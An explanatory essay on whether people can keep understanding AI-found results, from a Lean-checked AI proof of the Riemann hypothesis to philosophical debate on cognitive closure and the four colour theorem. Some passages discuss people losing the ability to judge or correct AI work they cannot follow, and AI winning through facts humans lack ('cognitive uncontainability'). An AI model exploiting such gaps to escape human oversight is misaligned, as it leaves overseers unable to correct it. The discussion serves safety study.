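# Can humans keep learning from AI systems that solve problems on their own?

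## What would it mean to keep learning from an AI that solves problems by itself?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve some research problems without a person supplying the main steps. Whether people can keep learning from such systems is partly a philosophical question about what human minds can grasp and partly a practical one about time, teaching and volume. In November 2026, a proof-checking program accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Nobody understood the whole proof at that point, and Alpöge admitted that he didn't either, the Hindustan Times reported in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

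For a while, mathematicians had very good reason to believe the hypothesis but could not explain why it holds. This used to be rare, because people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, and anyone who had done that could usually explain it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote three days after the announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

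### Understanding, and what people confuse with it

Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, predict what changes if its conditions change, and use its ideas elsewhere. For example, two even numbers always add up to an even number. Someone who understands this can explain that an even number of objects splits into pairs with nothing left over, and that the pairs stay intact when two such collections are combined. She can predict that an even number plus an odd one will be odd, because one object is left unpaired. She can also apply the idea to a case nobody taught her, such as adding two multiples of seven to get another multiple of seven.

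*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) defines understanding in much the same way, as a grasp of how and why the world works that shows in the ability to explain, predict and contest claims about it. Contesting a claim means challenging it and, if necessary, rejecting it, which someone who has only memorised an explanation will struggle to do.

Knowing that a result is true takes much less than understanding it. A child can know the fact about even numbers because a teacher told her. Heidari and Mohseni argue that knowledge can pass by testimony, while understanding requires the learner's own grasp. Using a result takes even less. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full account of how they work, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

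The feeling of understanding is harder to distinguish from understanding itself, because a fluent explanation can produce the feeling in someone who then fails at the first changed case. Heidari and Mohseni cite Messeri and Crockett's warning that AI may give scientists "illusions of understanding". This risk is the main reason to define understanding by what a person can do. That definition also makes understanding a matter of degree, since a person may be able to explain and predict but still fail to apply the idea to anything new.

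### How a computer checks a proof

Lean, the program that accepted the Riemann proof, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express. It relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it.

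A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how Lean checks a proof. The author first defines a number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*, then states that if *m* and *n* are both even, *m* + *n* is even. To prove this, the author must find a whole number that gives *m* + *n* when added to itself. Because *m* and *n* are even, there are whole numbers *k* and *l* with *m* = *k* + *k* and *n* = *l* + *l*. The author chooses *k* + *l* and uses the rules of arithmetic to show that *m* + *n* = (*k* + *l*) + (*k* + *l*). Lean turns all this into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks whether each one follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If any step doesn't, the proof fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, so it doesn't matter if an AI system made thousands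 of flawed attempts first.

An author could cheat by declaring as an axiom the thing that needs proof, or by filling a gap with a placeholder, so Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have a proof, includes using only the standard axioms. The kernel may also contain mistakes, as Lean has had bugs like any other software. Programmers have therefore written several versions of the kernel in different languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted a shortened version of that proof.

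A pass establishes that the statement as written follows from the axioms, given the definitions as written. When several kernels agree, there is very little doubt about that. But a definition may not mean what its name suggests. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library of Lean code in which "IsPrime" means that a number is prime and greater than 3. One can then correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who takes the name at face value will believe this of all primes, but it is false for 2 and 3. Lean's developers also warn in its reference manual that a pass shows that a statement has a proof, not that it is the statement anyone intended.

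A statement can also be empty, meaning that nothing satisfies its assumptions. Anything can be proved about even numbers that are odd, for example, because there are none. Impossible assumptions are much harder to spot in advanced mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, a 2026 study, describes one precaution, in which an AI model translated each Lean statement back into literal English and a second model compared the translation with the original claim. This seems sensible, but it again relies on AI models to judge what the statement means.

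How much work it takes a person to check a theorem's statement depends on the theorem. Guu notes that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, so a reader can inspect it quickly. The moonshine conjecture connects an enormous algebraic object called the Monster with a function from a distant part of mathematics, and its symbols are defined in libraries too large to inspect quickly. The work was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the shared library Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had reviewed.

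Lean's acceptance of the code also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies a step in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, where the Lean code proves a different bound from the one in the accompanying paper, using a different argument. Anyone who studies that step in the accompanying paper is studying something Lean did not check.

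The kernel returns only a yes or a no, so a pass doesn't explain why the result is true. In the proof about even numbers, the explanation is easy to see, because *k* + *l* is the two sets of pairs combined. The Riemann proof ran to about 17 million lines, and if those lines contain an explanation, someone has to extract it.

### Four questions in one

"Can humans keep up with AI?" bundles together at least four questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

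One question is whether the obstacle is a limit in principle or a limit in practice. A limit in principle means that no human could understand the solution, whatever the time, teaching and tools. A limit in practice means that people could understand it but will not, because they lack the time or memory, too few of them work on it, or nobody has found a good explanation. An argument with ten million easy steps presents only a limit in practice, though the difference may not matter to someone who lacks the time to work through it.

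Continued learning also differs from keeping pace. Humans continue to learn as long as they gain new understanding from AI systems, however much they still do not understand. They keep pace only if the share of AI findings they understand does not shrink. Suppose AI systems produce 100 findings in one year, and people come to understand 50 of them. The next year the systems produce 2,000 findings, and people come to understand 200 of them. People have learned four times as much as the year before, but the share they understand has dropped from a half to a tenth.

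Mathematics already has AI output on this scale. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on October 6, 2026. The Indian Express reported that, days later, only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, so even checking had not kept up. Within weeks, according to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had condensed a 49-page argument released that month to half a page. This is a satisfying example of people continuing to learn from AI, but it is one result among several hundred.

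Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, but physics still works because other people can. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a community can understand something no single member fully grasps, provided that actual people hold the parts and the community as a whole can check and contest the claim. If every specialist assumes that some other specialist understands it, there may be no understanding at all.

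People may also work unaided or with the help of AI, which can turn code into prose, answer questions and point out the key step. Understanding gained with a machine's help should still count, as it does when books or teachers help, as long as the person can use it afterwards without the AI. Heidari and Mohseni also want the community to keep its skills and not become wholly dependent on a particular AI system.

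For the Riemann proof, the answer to some of these questions is yes and to others no. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb whose team turned the code into prose, told the Croatian outlet srednja.hr in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that a professional mathematician could read and check the whole argument, but would probably need several years. So there is no sign of a limit in principle, but the practical limit for one person is severe. A community with AI help does far better. Several dozen AI agents, guided by mathematicians, took four days to work through the hardest part, and Slijepčević said that about two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians already understood the key elements well. Reading and checking a proof is still less than understanding it, and he and others are looking for a shorter one that would show more directly why the hypothesis is true.

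### How much AI systems do by themselves

Autonomy comes in degrees. For example, Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude supplied key steps. Outside mathematics, much of research consists of deciding which experiment to run next and how to interpret the result, and a proof checker can't help with those decisions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them but never wrote the code. A second AI agent, the same in every run, carried out each experiment on a single H100, a processor common in AI research, and reported back. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, with up to 40 hours of processor time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn used the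 best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the processor time to reach the same score. The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only eight problems (the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, with the efficiency of the leading models doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of processor time, has risen more slowly and shows no similar acceleration.

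The AI worked autonomously, but on problems that Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen and set up with quick, reliable scoring. When they withheld the scoring on four of the problems, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by half or more, though with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise.

The result about novelty may matter most for human learning. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the submissions with the published literature, and it found no new structural components. The human experts' submissions had none either. An expert who studied the winning solutions should therefore find mostly familiar parts, combined in new ways or somewhat altered, which are much easier to learn from than 17 million lines of Lean.

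Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, worry most about work that has no quick and reliable score, such as proposals for safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge such proposals by comparing their choices with the preferences of experienced human researchers. The model Fable 5 agreed with those preferences on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. This measure is only as good as the researchers' ability to understand what they are judging. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI system's past accuracy does not guarantee that it will stay accurate in new domains or that it pursues human ends, and that confirming either requires a check that does not rely wholly on the system itself. People who cannot follow a system's work may be unable to judge it or to correct it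 when it goes wrong. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem by looking for ways to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are.

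## Could an AI know something that no human could ever understand?

The Riemann proof is very long but within human reach. A limit in principle would be stranger, because even unlimited time would not help.

In the 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a feature of the world if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that feature. Some problems might be closed to every possible mind, while others are closed only to some minds, as arithmetic is closed to armadillos but open to people. If no possible mind can solve a problem, AI systems cannot solve it either. An AI could therefore know something that humans never could only if the problem is open to machines and closed to people.

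### Minds as evolved organs

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) considers it a truism that human understanding has limits. He argues that because people are organisms, the genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings. Genes guide the brain's development too, so whatever enables people to learn languages and do science should also rule out some other ways of thinking. We already accept this about other animals. Rats can learn very complicated mazes, but not a prime number maze. The essay *Cognitive Capacity* describes this as a maze where the rat has to turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on through the primes. Chomsky thinks no amount of training will help, because rats lack the concept of a prime number.

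Chomsky calls questions that humans can answer "problems" and those they can't "mysteries". What counts as a mystery depends on the species, so a differently built intelligence might easily answer questions that are mysteries to humans.

Few people who accept modern biology will deny that the brain is an organ with a genetic basis. The weak point in Chomsky's argument is the step from a fixed structure to a fixed range of thoughts. A laptop has a fixed structure too, but it can run programs that its designers never imagined. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that other animals may resemble an adding machine, which can only ever do a few things, while people resemble a general-purpose computer, which can do something new whenever somebody writes a new program. If so, we can learn little about our own limits from the rat's. Nobody has shown that human thought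 is that general, but Chomsky hasn't shown that it isn't, as his argument requires.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more broadly that every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. If he is right, AI systems would also have mysteries, which might or might not be the same as ours.

Some people add that there was no evolutionary pressure for humans to understand more. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that natural selection tends not to produce abilities a species doesn't need, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children. Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that large brains use a lot of energy and would never have evolved if they had not made the world intelligible. I doubt either argument can settle much, because an ability that evolved for one purpose often turns out to serve others.

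Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens would have noticed that humans had only ever dealt with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and they might have concluded that humans could never understand curved space-time unless their biology changed. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet universities now teach courses on curved space-time. The story shows how easily an observer can be wrong about a particular limit, but it doesn't show that human understanding has no limits, because the aliens might have been right about some other idea that nobody has thought of yet.

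### McGinn's example

McGinn goes further than Chomsky's general argument and defends a specific example. He asks how the brain, a lump of tissue, produces conscious experiences such as seeing yellow. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and argues that people will never find out what it is. Critics call this view "mysterianism", but McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, protests that neither he nor Chomsky ever meant anything mystical.

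McGinn argues that neither introspection nor studying the brain can lead humans to the property that accounts for consciousness. Introspection shows them their experience, but not how it depends on the brain. When they study the brain, their senses present things in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain why there is any experience at all. Scientists often infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but McGinn replies that they do this to explain what they observe. In a brain they observe physical activity, which they can explain without mentioning consciousness, so their explanations will never lead them to the property that accounts for it.

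This argument works only if people have no way of forming concepts except through the senses and introspection. McGinn makes an exception for mathematics, whose concepts don't seem to come from either. He suggests that a mind that thought about brains the way people think about numbers might solve the problem easily. But people can already think that way about numbers, and he doesn't explain why they could never think that way about brains.

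He also relies heavily on how baffling the problem feels. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that people might find the true theory of something and still be unable to grasp it intuitively. For example, nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. But dragging a square sideways to make a cube doubles its corners from 4 to 8, and dragging the cube through a fourth dimension doubles them again to 16. Someone who follows this understands quite a lot about the tesseract, since she can explain why it has 16 corners, predict that the five-dimensional version has 32, and use the same idea to count edges.

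McGinn's 1989 paper is about how people form concepts, which does bear on whether they could ever find the theory. But at the crucial step, he asks readers to imagine any visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery. He predicts that they will fail, but their failure would be evidence only about what they can imagine.

Gravity is a useful precedent. According to Chomsky, scientists in the seventeenth century thought they understood something only if they could see it as a machine whose parts push against each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space with nothing pushing, and Newton himself found this absurd. Nobody made gravity intelligible in the old sense, so physicists stopped requiring that and settled for a theory they could understand and use. Chomsky thinks this lowered the goals of science. But if understanding means being able to explain, predict and apply,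 physicists kept most of it when they gave up the mechanical picture.

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, an AI might not understand it any better than we do. He says that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants as long as they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) goes further, arguing that no system able to represent the signals it receives can explain its most basic elements in terms of what it builds from them. On that view, people and machines face the same obstacle, so consciousness is not an example of something an AI could understand but humans couldn't.

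### Chimpanzees and ants

A simpler argument is that an AI may one day be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum mechanics, no matter how patiently they're taught, so such an AI would presumably understand things that humans can't.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an even wider gap. He imagines humans devoting themselves to serving ants and describes the results in seven short fictional memoirs. In one, humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to ant colonies, and then kill them. The ants didn't foresee this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they can't grasp what an anteater farm is. In another, humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants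 where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and has some ants accelerated to nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would have to be very different from ants.

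The memoirs convey well what such a gap would be like, but they assume that it exists. Conitzer does consider whether humans could, with enough effort and help, learn to understand anything important that an AI knows. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and points out that after a century physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful about the same example, because experienced physicists can often sense that a result is wrong, or estimate it, before they do the full calculation. Quantum mechanics is also an odd example of something beyond human minds, since humans developed it.

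The comparison with animals also combines the claim that an AI could be far more capable than people with the claim that it could have concepts people can't learn. The first can be true without the second. A calculator multiplies far better than anyone alive, but a child can understand what it does.

People who doubt the comparison between humans and ants usually point to language. An ant can't ask what a farm is, but a person who doesn't understand something can ask about it and use each new word to understand the next thing. In one online debate about superintelligence, a participant asked whether a chimpanzee looking at an ant might have felt equally pleased with itself. One reply is that no chimpanzee could have put the argument into words, and language may be the difference that matters, though it may also be only the most impressive difference humans can notice.

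Another participant argued that humans built civilisations almost as soon as they were intelligent enough, so they are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could have done so. This is a good reason to expect that much more intelligent minds are possible, but it does not show whether humans could follow those minds' explanations.

### The air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, calls an AI "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by using facts that people don't know. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an online reference page, gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. She would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because the machine depends on facts about gases and electricity that nobody knew then.

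The example assumes that nobody switches the machine on or explains how it works. Suppose somebody does explain it. A gas gets hot when you squeeze it. If you let it lose that heat outdoors and then let it expand, it becomes colder than it was at the start, and you can use it to cool the room. A bright person in the tenth century could learn this, especially with a pump to experiment on, and with more lessons she could learn what drives the motor.

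The example shows that people may be unable to recognise a good plan in advance, which is a serious problem if they have to approve it before anyone has taught them the background. A chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner, unlike the medieval householder, faces a limit in principle, since no explanation we know how to give would help it. We can't tell from the example whether people faced with an advanced AI would be more like the householder or the chimpanzee.

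### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He went through the argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

A general-purpose computer can imitate any other computer if it has the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch says that human brains are general in the same sense, since a person can work through the steps of any program. Another mind's hardware could then be better only in speed and memory, and people can add both with technology. Deutsch argues that even if an alien or an AI had special hardware for thoughts that humans can't have, that hardware could only be another computer. If people built a device that sent the same signals and connected it to a human brain,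 it would do the same job.

The rest of the argument is about software. People can invent explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones. Deutsch thinks that this ability arrived in a single jump and that no higher kind of ability exists. He concludes that AI systems may think faster and remember more, but will never use a concept that humans are inherently unable to understand. He also argues that a realm that only superhumans could explain would be like a realm of gods, which people could invoke to account for anything. This comparison seems hasty, because rats cannot solve a prime number maze even though nothing about the maze is supernatural.

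The most important objection is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Suppose someone who knows no mathematics learns the rules of Lean's kernel and applies them by hand to the whole Riemann proof. Given enough time, she will find that every step is valid without knowing what the proof is about.

Deutsch can answer that he never said they were the same, which is why he needs the part about software. But then the universality of computers barely supports his conclusion. An ant's brain may be universal in the same technical sense, but nobody expects to teach physics to ants. Deutsch told Patel that one could probably give an ape a human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If that counts as teaching, apes have no limit in principle either, and the claim about humans is much less impressive than it sounded. If it doesn't, Deutsch has to show that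 humans can acquire every possible explanation without such changes, which no theorem about computers shows.

Memory is a further difficulty, because every brain is finite and so none is strictly universal. Deutsch accepts this and says that people can add memory as they need it. But a notebook adds far more to what a person can store than to what she can think about at once. People usually get around this by grouping things together. Once a child has the idea of an even number, for example, she no longer has to think about all the pairs. If every explanation breaks down into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind, notebooks and good teaching will be enough. Even with their help, a person could not understand an explanation with ten thousand parts that make sense only when considered all together, but nobody knows whether such explanations exist.

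Deutsch would deal with such a case by adding memory to the brain. Conitzer asks only about humans who talk to an AI much as they talk to each other, and explicitly excludes people who have merged with machines or altered their biology. So the two may disagree less than they seem to, because an unaltered human might be unable to understand something that a heavily altered one could. Whether that would be a limit on human understanding depends on whether an implant that does part of the thinking is a tool or part of a new thinker.

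Chomsky has replied directly to Deutsch that the search for better explanations may well be infinite, but that something infinite can still have limits. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, and none of them is in Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that people have no limits because they never run out of new ideas. Deutsch claims that human thought is universal, which would rule out limits of this kind, but he hasn't established it.

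It is also hard to say what evidence would count against Deutsch's view. In a national literacy survey, 21–24% of Americans scored at the lowest level and struggled with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He said they lack the cultural background and the desire to go through the process, much as a friend of his will never learn Mandarin because he will never want to enough. Deutsch may be right about many of them, but if we attribute every failure to learn to culture or motivation, no failure could show that someone had reached a limit.

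### What people can do with help

Boudry and colleagues are optimistic for a reason that doesn't depend on brains being universal. They say that people who believe in closure tend to consider one person working without help. Nobody can see X-rays, but scientists study them with film that makes them visible. Similarly, writing extends memory, and mathematical models allow scientists to study the climate, which nobody could work out in their head. Groups also understand more than any one member does, as did the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson.

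Comparisons help too, and people can build one on another. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired sideways from a very high mountain. Once people were used to the idea of planets going round the sun, Ernest Rutherford could use it to explain the atom, with electrons in place of planets. Physics students later learn what is wrong with Rutherford's picture, but it helps them reach a better one.

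Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a problem permanently closed should have to show that no combination of such aids, including those not yet invented, would bring people any closer to a solution. They expect progress to become slower and more expensive rather than to stop suddenly, though a slowdown of that kind would still be a limit in practice.

Their examples are impressive, but they are all successes. Any ideas that humans could never form would be missing from the history of science, and nobody would notice. In the online debate, one participant wrote that a motivated human with enough time could apparently grasp anything. Another quoted the sentence back and attributed it to "a human", presumably to suggest that humans may not be able to see the limits of their own understanding.

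People might notice some of their limits, though. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, but it could still see that something about matter needed explaining, and it would stay puzzled forever. Lasting puzzlement could therefore be a sign of closure, but not a reliable one, since people have often solved problems after centuries of puzzlement.

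It seems fair to ask McGinn how he can know so much about an explanation that he says nobody can find. Deutsch should also have to explain how he knows his claim is true, because it covers every possible explanation and people have seen only the ones they could understand.

### Does it matter for safety?

The online debate began with the question of whether an AI could think a thought that no human could understand in a billion years. One participant answered that he had no idea, and that it didn't matter for the risk from AI or for any other practical purpose. Another gave the example of a medieval lord whose enemy has gunpowder. Someone could teach the lord how gunpowder works, but that wouldn't help him during the battle.

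The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, makes the same point against Deutsch, who had written that humans and AIs will always be equal in every important sense. Häggström says that by this reasoning he couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, because he is a universal explainer too. His argument doesn't refute Deutsch's claim about understanding, but it shows that the claim offers very little protection.

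The question matters more for people who want to direct an AI than for people who want to know whether it is dangerous. Conitzer worries that humans can't give sensible instructions about options for which they have no concepts, even to an AI that wants to obey them. Better teaching could solve this problem if the concepts are merely unfamiliar, but if humans can't grasp them, the humans themselves would have to change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes seriously the argument that human concepts might be inadequate for understanding a superintelligent AI, and suggests that knowing this could be useful. A developer who knew it would at least have a reason not to base a safety plan on understanding the system.

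### What would count as evidence

Nobody knows whether humans can form any concept or just a very broad range of them, or whether every explanation can be broken into parts that a person can hold in mind. Nor does anyone know whether a more capable mind would use different kinds of concepts or only more of the same kind. Researchers can begin to investigate this last question because they can look inside AI systems.

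In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose searching language models for xeno-representations, patterns of activity that reliably affect a model's behaviour but don't match any human concept. Researchers can already find patterns of activity in a model, measure when they occur and change them to see what happens. One group, for instance, found a pattern associated with refusing requests, and the model refused much less often when they removed it. But they were looking for refusal, so they already had a concept for what they found.

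They also give a mathematical reason to think that such things could exist. One can put all finite descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. But no numbered list can include every way of dividing an infinite set of internal states into two groups, so some of these distinctions have no description. The argument is correct, but it applies to an idealised model with infinitely many states, and a real computer has only finitely many. It also applies to descriptions in any language, including one that an AI might invent. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions that humans can't describe.

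People may be able to understand a pattern even if they have no name for it. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and English has one word for both, but English speakers can see the difference and learn the Russian words. Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish xeno-representations from ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once someone presents them. Much of what AI systems discover could be of the second kind.

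The prime number maze suggests what stronger evidence would look like. The rat fails even though the rule is short, so the rule's length can't explain the failure. The human equivalent would be a fairly simple distinction that an AI system repeatedly uses to make correct predictions. Able people would try to learn it over several years from human and AI teachers using many different methods. If they still did no better than chance on new cases and weren't improving, while AI systems of quite different designs learned it easily, then a limit in principle on human understanding would be a serious explanation. Chomsky (2020) also thinks people should look for their limits by experiment while still trying to exceed them.

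Even this wouldn't be proof, since somebody might later find a better way to teach the distinction. A success would be easier to interpret. If people learned the distinction well enough to explain it and use it on new cases, that would show that this particular limit doesn't exist, though there could be others.

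## If humans could understand anything in principle, would time and length still stop them?

Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand every possible explanation, each person has only a few decades of working life, and somebody has to write the explanation first. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguishes two reasons people might be unable to understand an AI system's proof. It may be badly explained, in which case a better writer could make it understandable. Or it may be so complex that nobody could understand it in a lifetime, however well it was explained.

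A mathematician who gets lost on the first page can't easily tell which of these has happened. The Riemann proof looked at first like a case of excessive complexity. It had 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. It was roughly 250,000 pages long, according to an essay in Nautilus. Someone who read for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years at ten seconds a line, or 125 years at an hour a page. Yet Slijepčević estimated that one professional would need several years, and mathematicians have been shortening the argument since. Much of the length came from the way the proof was written, so a proof's initial length is a poor guide to how long people will need to understand it.

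A lifetime limits how much one person can read, but mathematicians have long shared the work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand one part, that nobody understands the whole, and that this is fine. Twenty people with 30 working years each have 600 years between them. But sharing the work helps only if the argument divides into parts that people can understand separately. An author who relies on a colleague's lemma, an intermediate result, has to know what the lemma states but can ignore how the colleague proved it. If every part depended on the details of every other part, 20 readers would be no better off than one.

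### The four colour theorem

Philosophers call a proof unsurveyable if it is too long for any person to read and check as a whole. Their standard example is the proof of the four colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

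Anyone can follow the plan of the proof. Draw a dot for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours, then add lines until every gap is a triangle, which can only make the colouring harder. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If one of its dots had only three neighbours, you could remove that dot, colour the rest with four colours (which is possible because the rest is smaller) and put the dot back in a colour its neighbours don't use. The map then wouldn't need five colours, so the smallest such map has no dot with three neighbours.

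A dot with four neighbours takes more work, because the neighbours may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the dot. If no path of alternating red and blue dots connects the red neighbour to the blue one, you can swap the two colours along every red-and-blue path that starts at the red neighbour. The red neighbour becomes blue, and red is free for the missing dot. If a path does connect them, it forms a loop with the missing dot that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. No path of green and yellow dots can cross this loop, so you can swap those two colours on the green neighbour's side instead.

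Every map has a dot with five neighbours or fewer. Euler's formula implies that a triangulated map with *V* dots has 3*V* − 6 lines. Each line gives a neighbour to two dots, so the dots have 6*V* − 12 neighbours in total, an average of just under six. If colour swapping also worked for five neighbours, the proof would fit on a page or two. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that it did, and Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.

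Appel and Haken got around the problem by removing whole clusters of dots instead of single ones. They listed 1,482 clusters, called reducible configurations, that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain, and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. To show that each cluster was reducible, a computer went through the possible colourings of the ring of dots around it and found swaps that repaired the bad ones. Neil Robertson and three colleagues later cut the list to 633 clusters, but *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that every correct proof still uses a computer for cases that people couldn't reliably check. The paper's proof, of a stronger result, uses more than 8,200 clusters and covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which a program sorts into manageable groups.

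In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four colour theorem has changed what "proof" means. Until then a proof was something a mathematician could read through and check, but nobody can do that with this one. Belief in the theorem therefore rests partly on evidence that a machine works properly, much as belief in an experimental result does. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who trust a brilliant colleague, Simon, because he has proved many results in ways they can follow. When Simon begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for them, they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko saw no logical difference between "Simon says" and "the computer says", although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

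The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof, so Appel and Haken changed only the method of checking. That seems right about verification, and Lean strengthens his case, because people wrote its kernel and can read it, whereas nobody could inspect Simon in that way. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, still defend a position close to Tymoczko's, that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people insight. But people can learn the same amount from the text whether or not it counts as a proof.

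People have learned a good deal from the four colour theorem. A reader of the proof can explain why removing a cluster works and why every map must have dots with few neighbours. To explain why these particular clusters are enough, she can only report that a search found no gaps. Inoue and colleagues chose this division deliberately. They used a computer wherever the code was simpler to understand than the same analysis by hand, and they write that no human needs to look at their clusters. They want people to understand the new fact that every map contains many separate places where the colouring can start, and that the number of places grows in proportion to the size of the map. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one. In Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem*, Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, compares these places to handles. Because there are so many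 of them, a program can colour a map of *n* countries in a time proportional to *n* log *n*, where the older method took a time proportional to *n*².

Fifty years after the computer proof, people understand the theorem better, but they haven't found a short proof, and the list of cases is longer than ever. Mikkel Thorup, another member of the team, calls the belief that such a simple statement must have a simple proof a "four-colour disease". He guesses that at least a thousand mathematicians have caught it, according to Interia's *Algorytm rozwiązał słynną zagadkę po 174 latach. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

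### Short statements with enormous proofs

Logic does not support that belief. An example is the sentence "No proof of this sentence in Peano arithmetic has fewer than a googolplex of symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence had a shorter proof, it would be false, and that proof would give a disproof of it in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic would then both prove and disprove the sentence. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no shorter proof exists, and the sentence is true.

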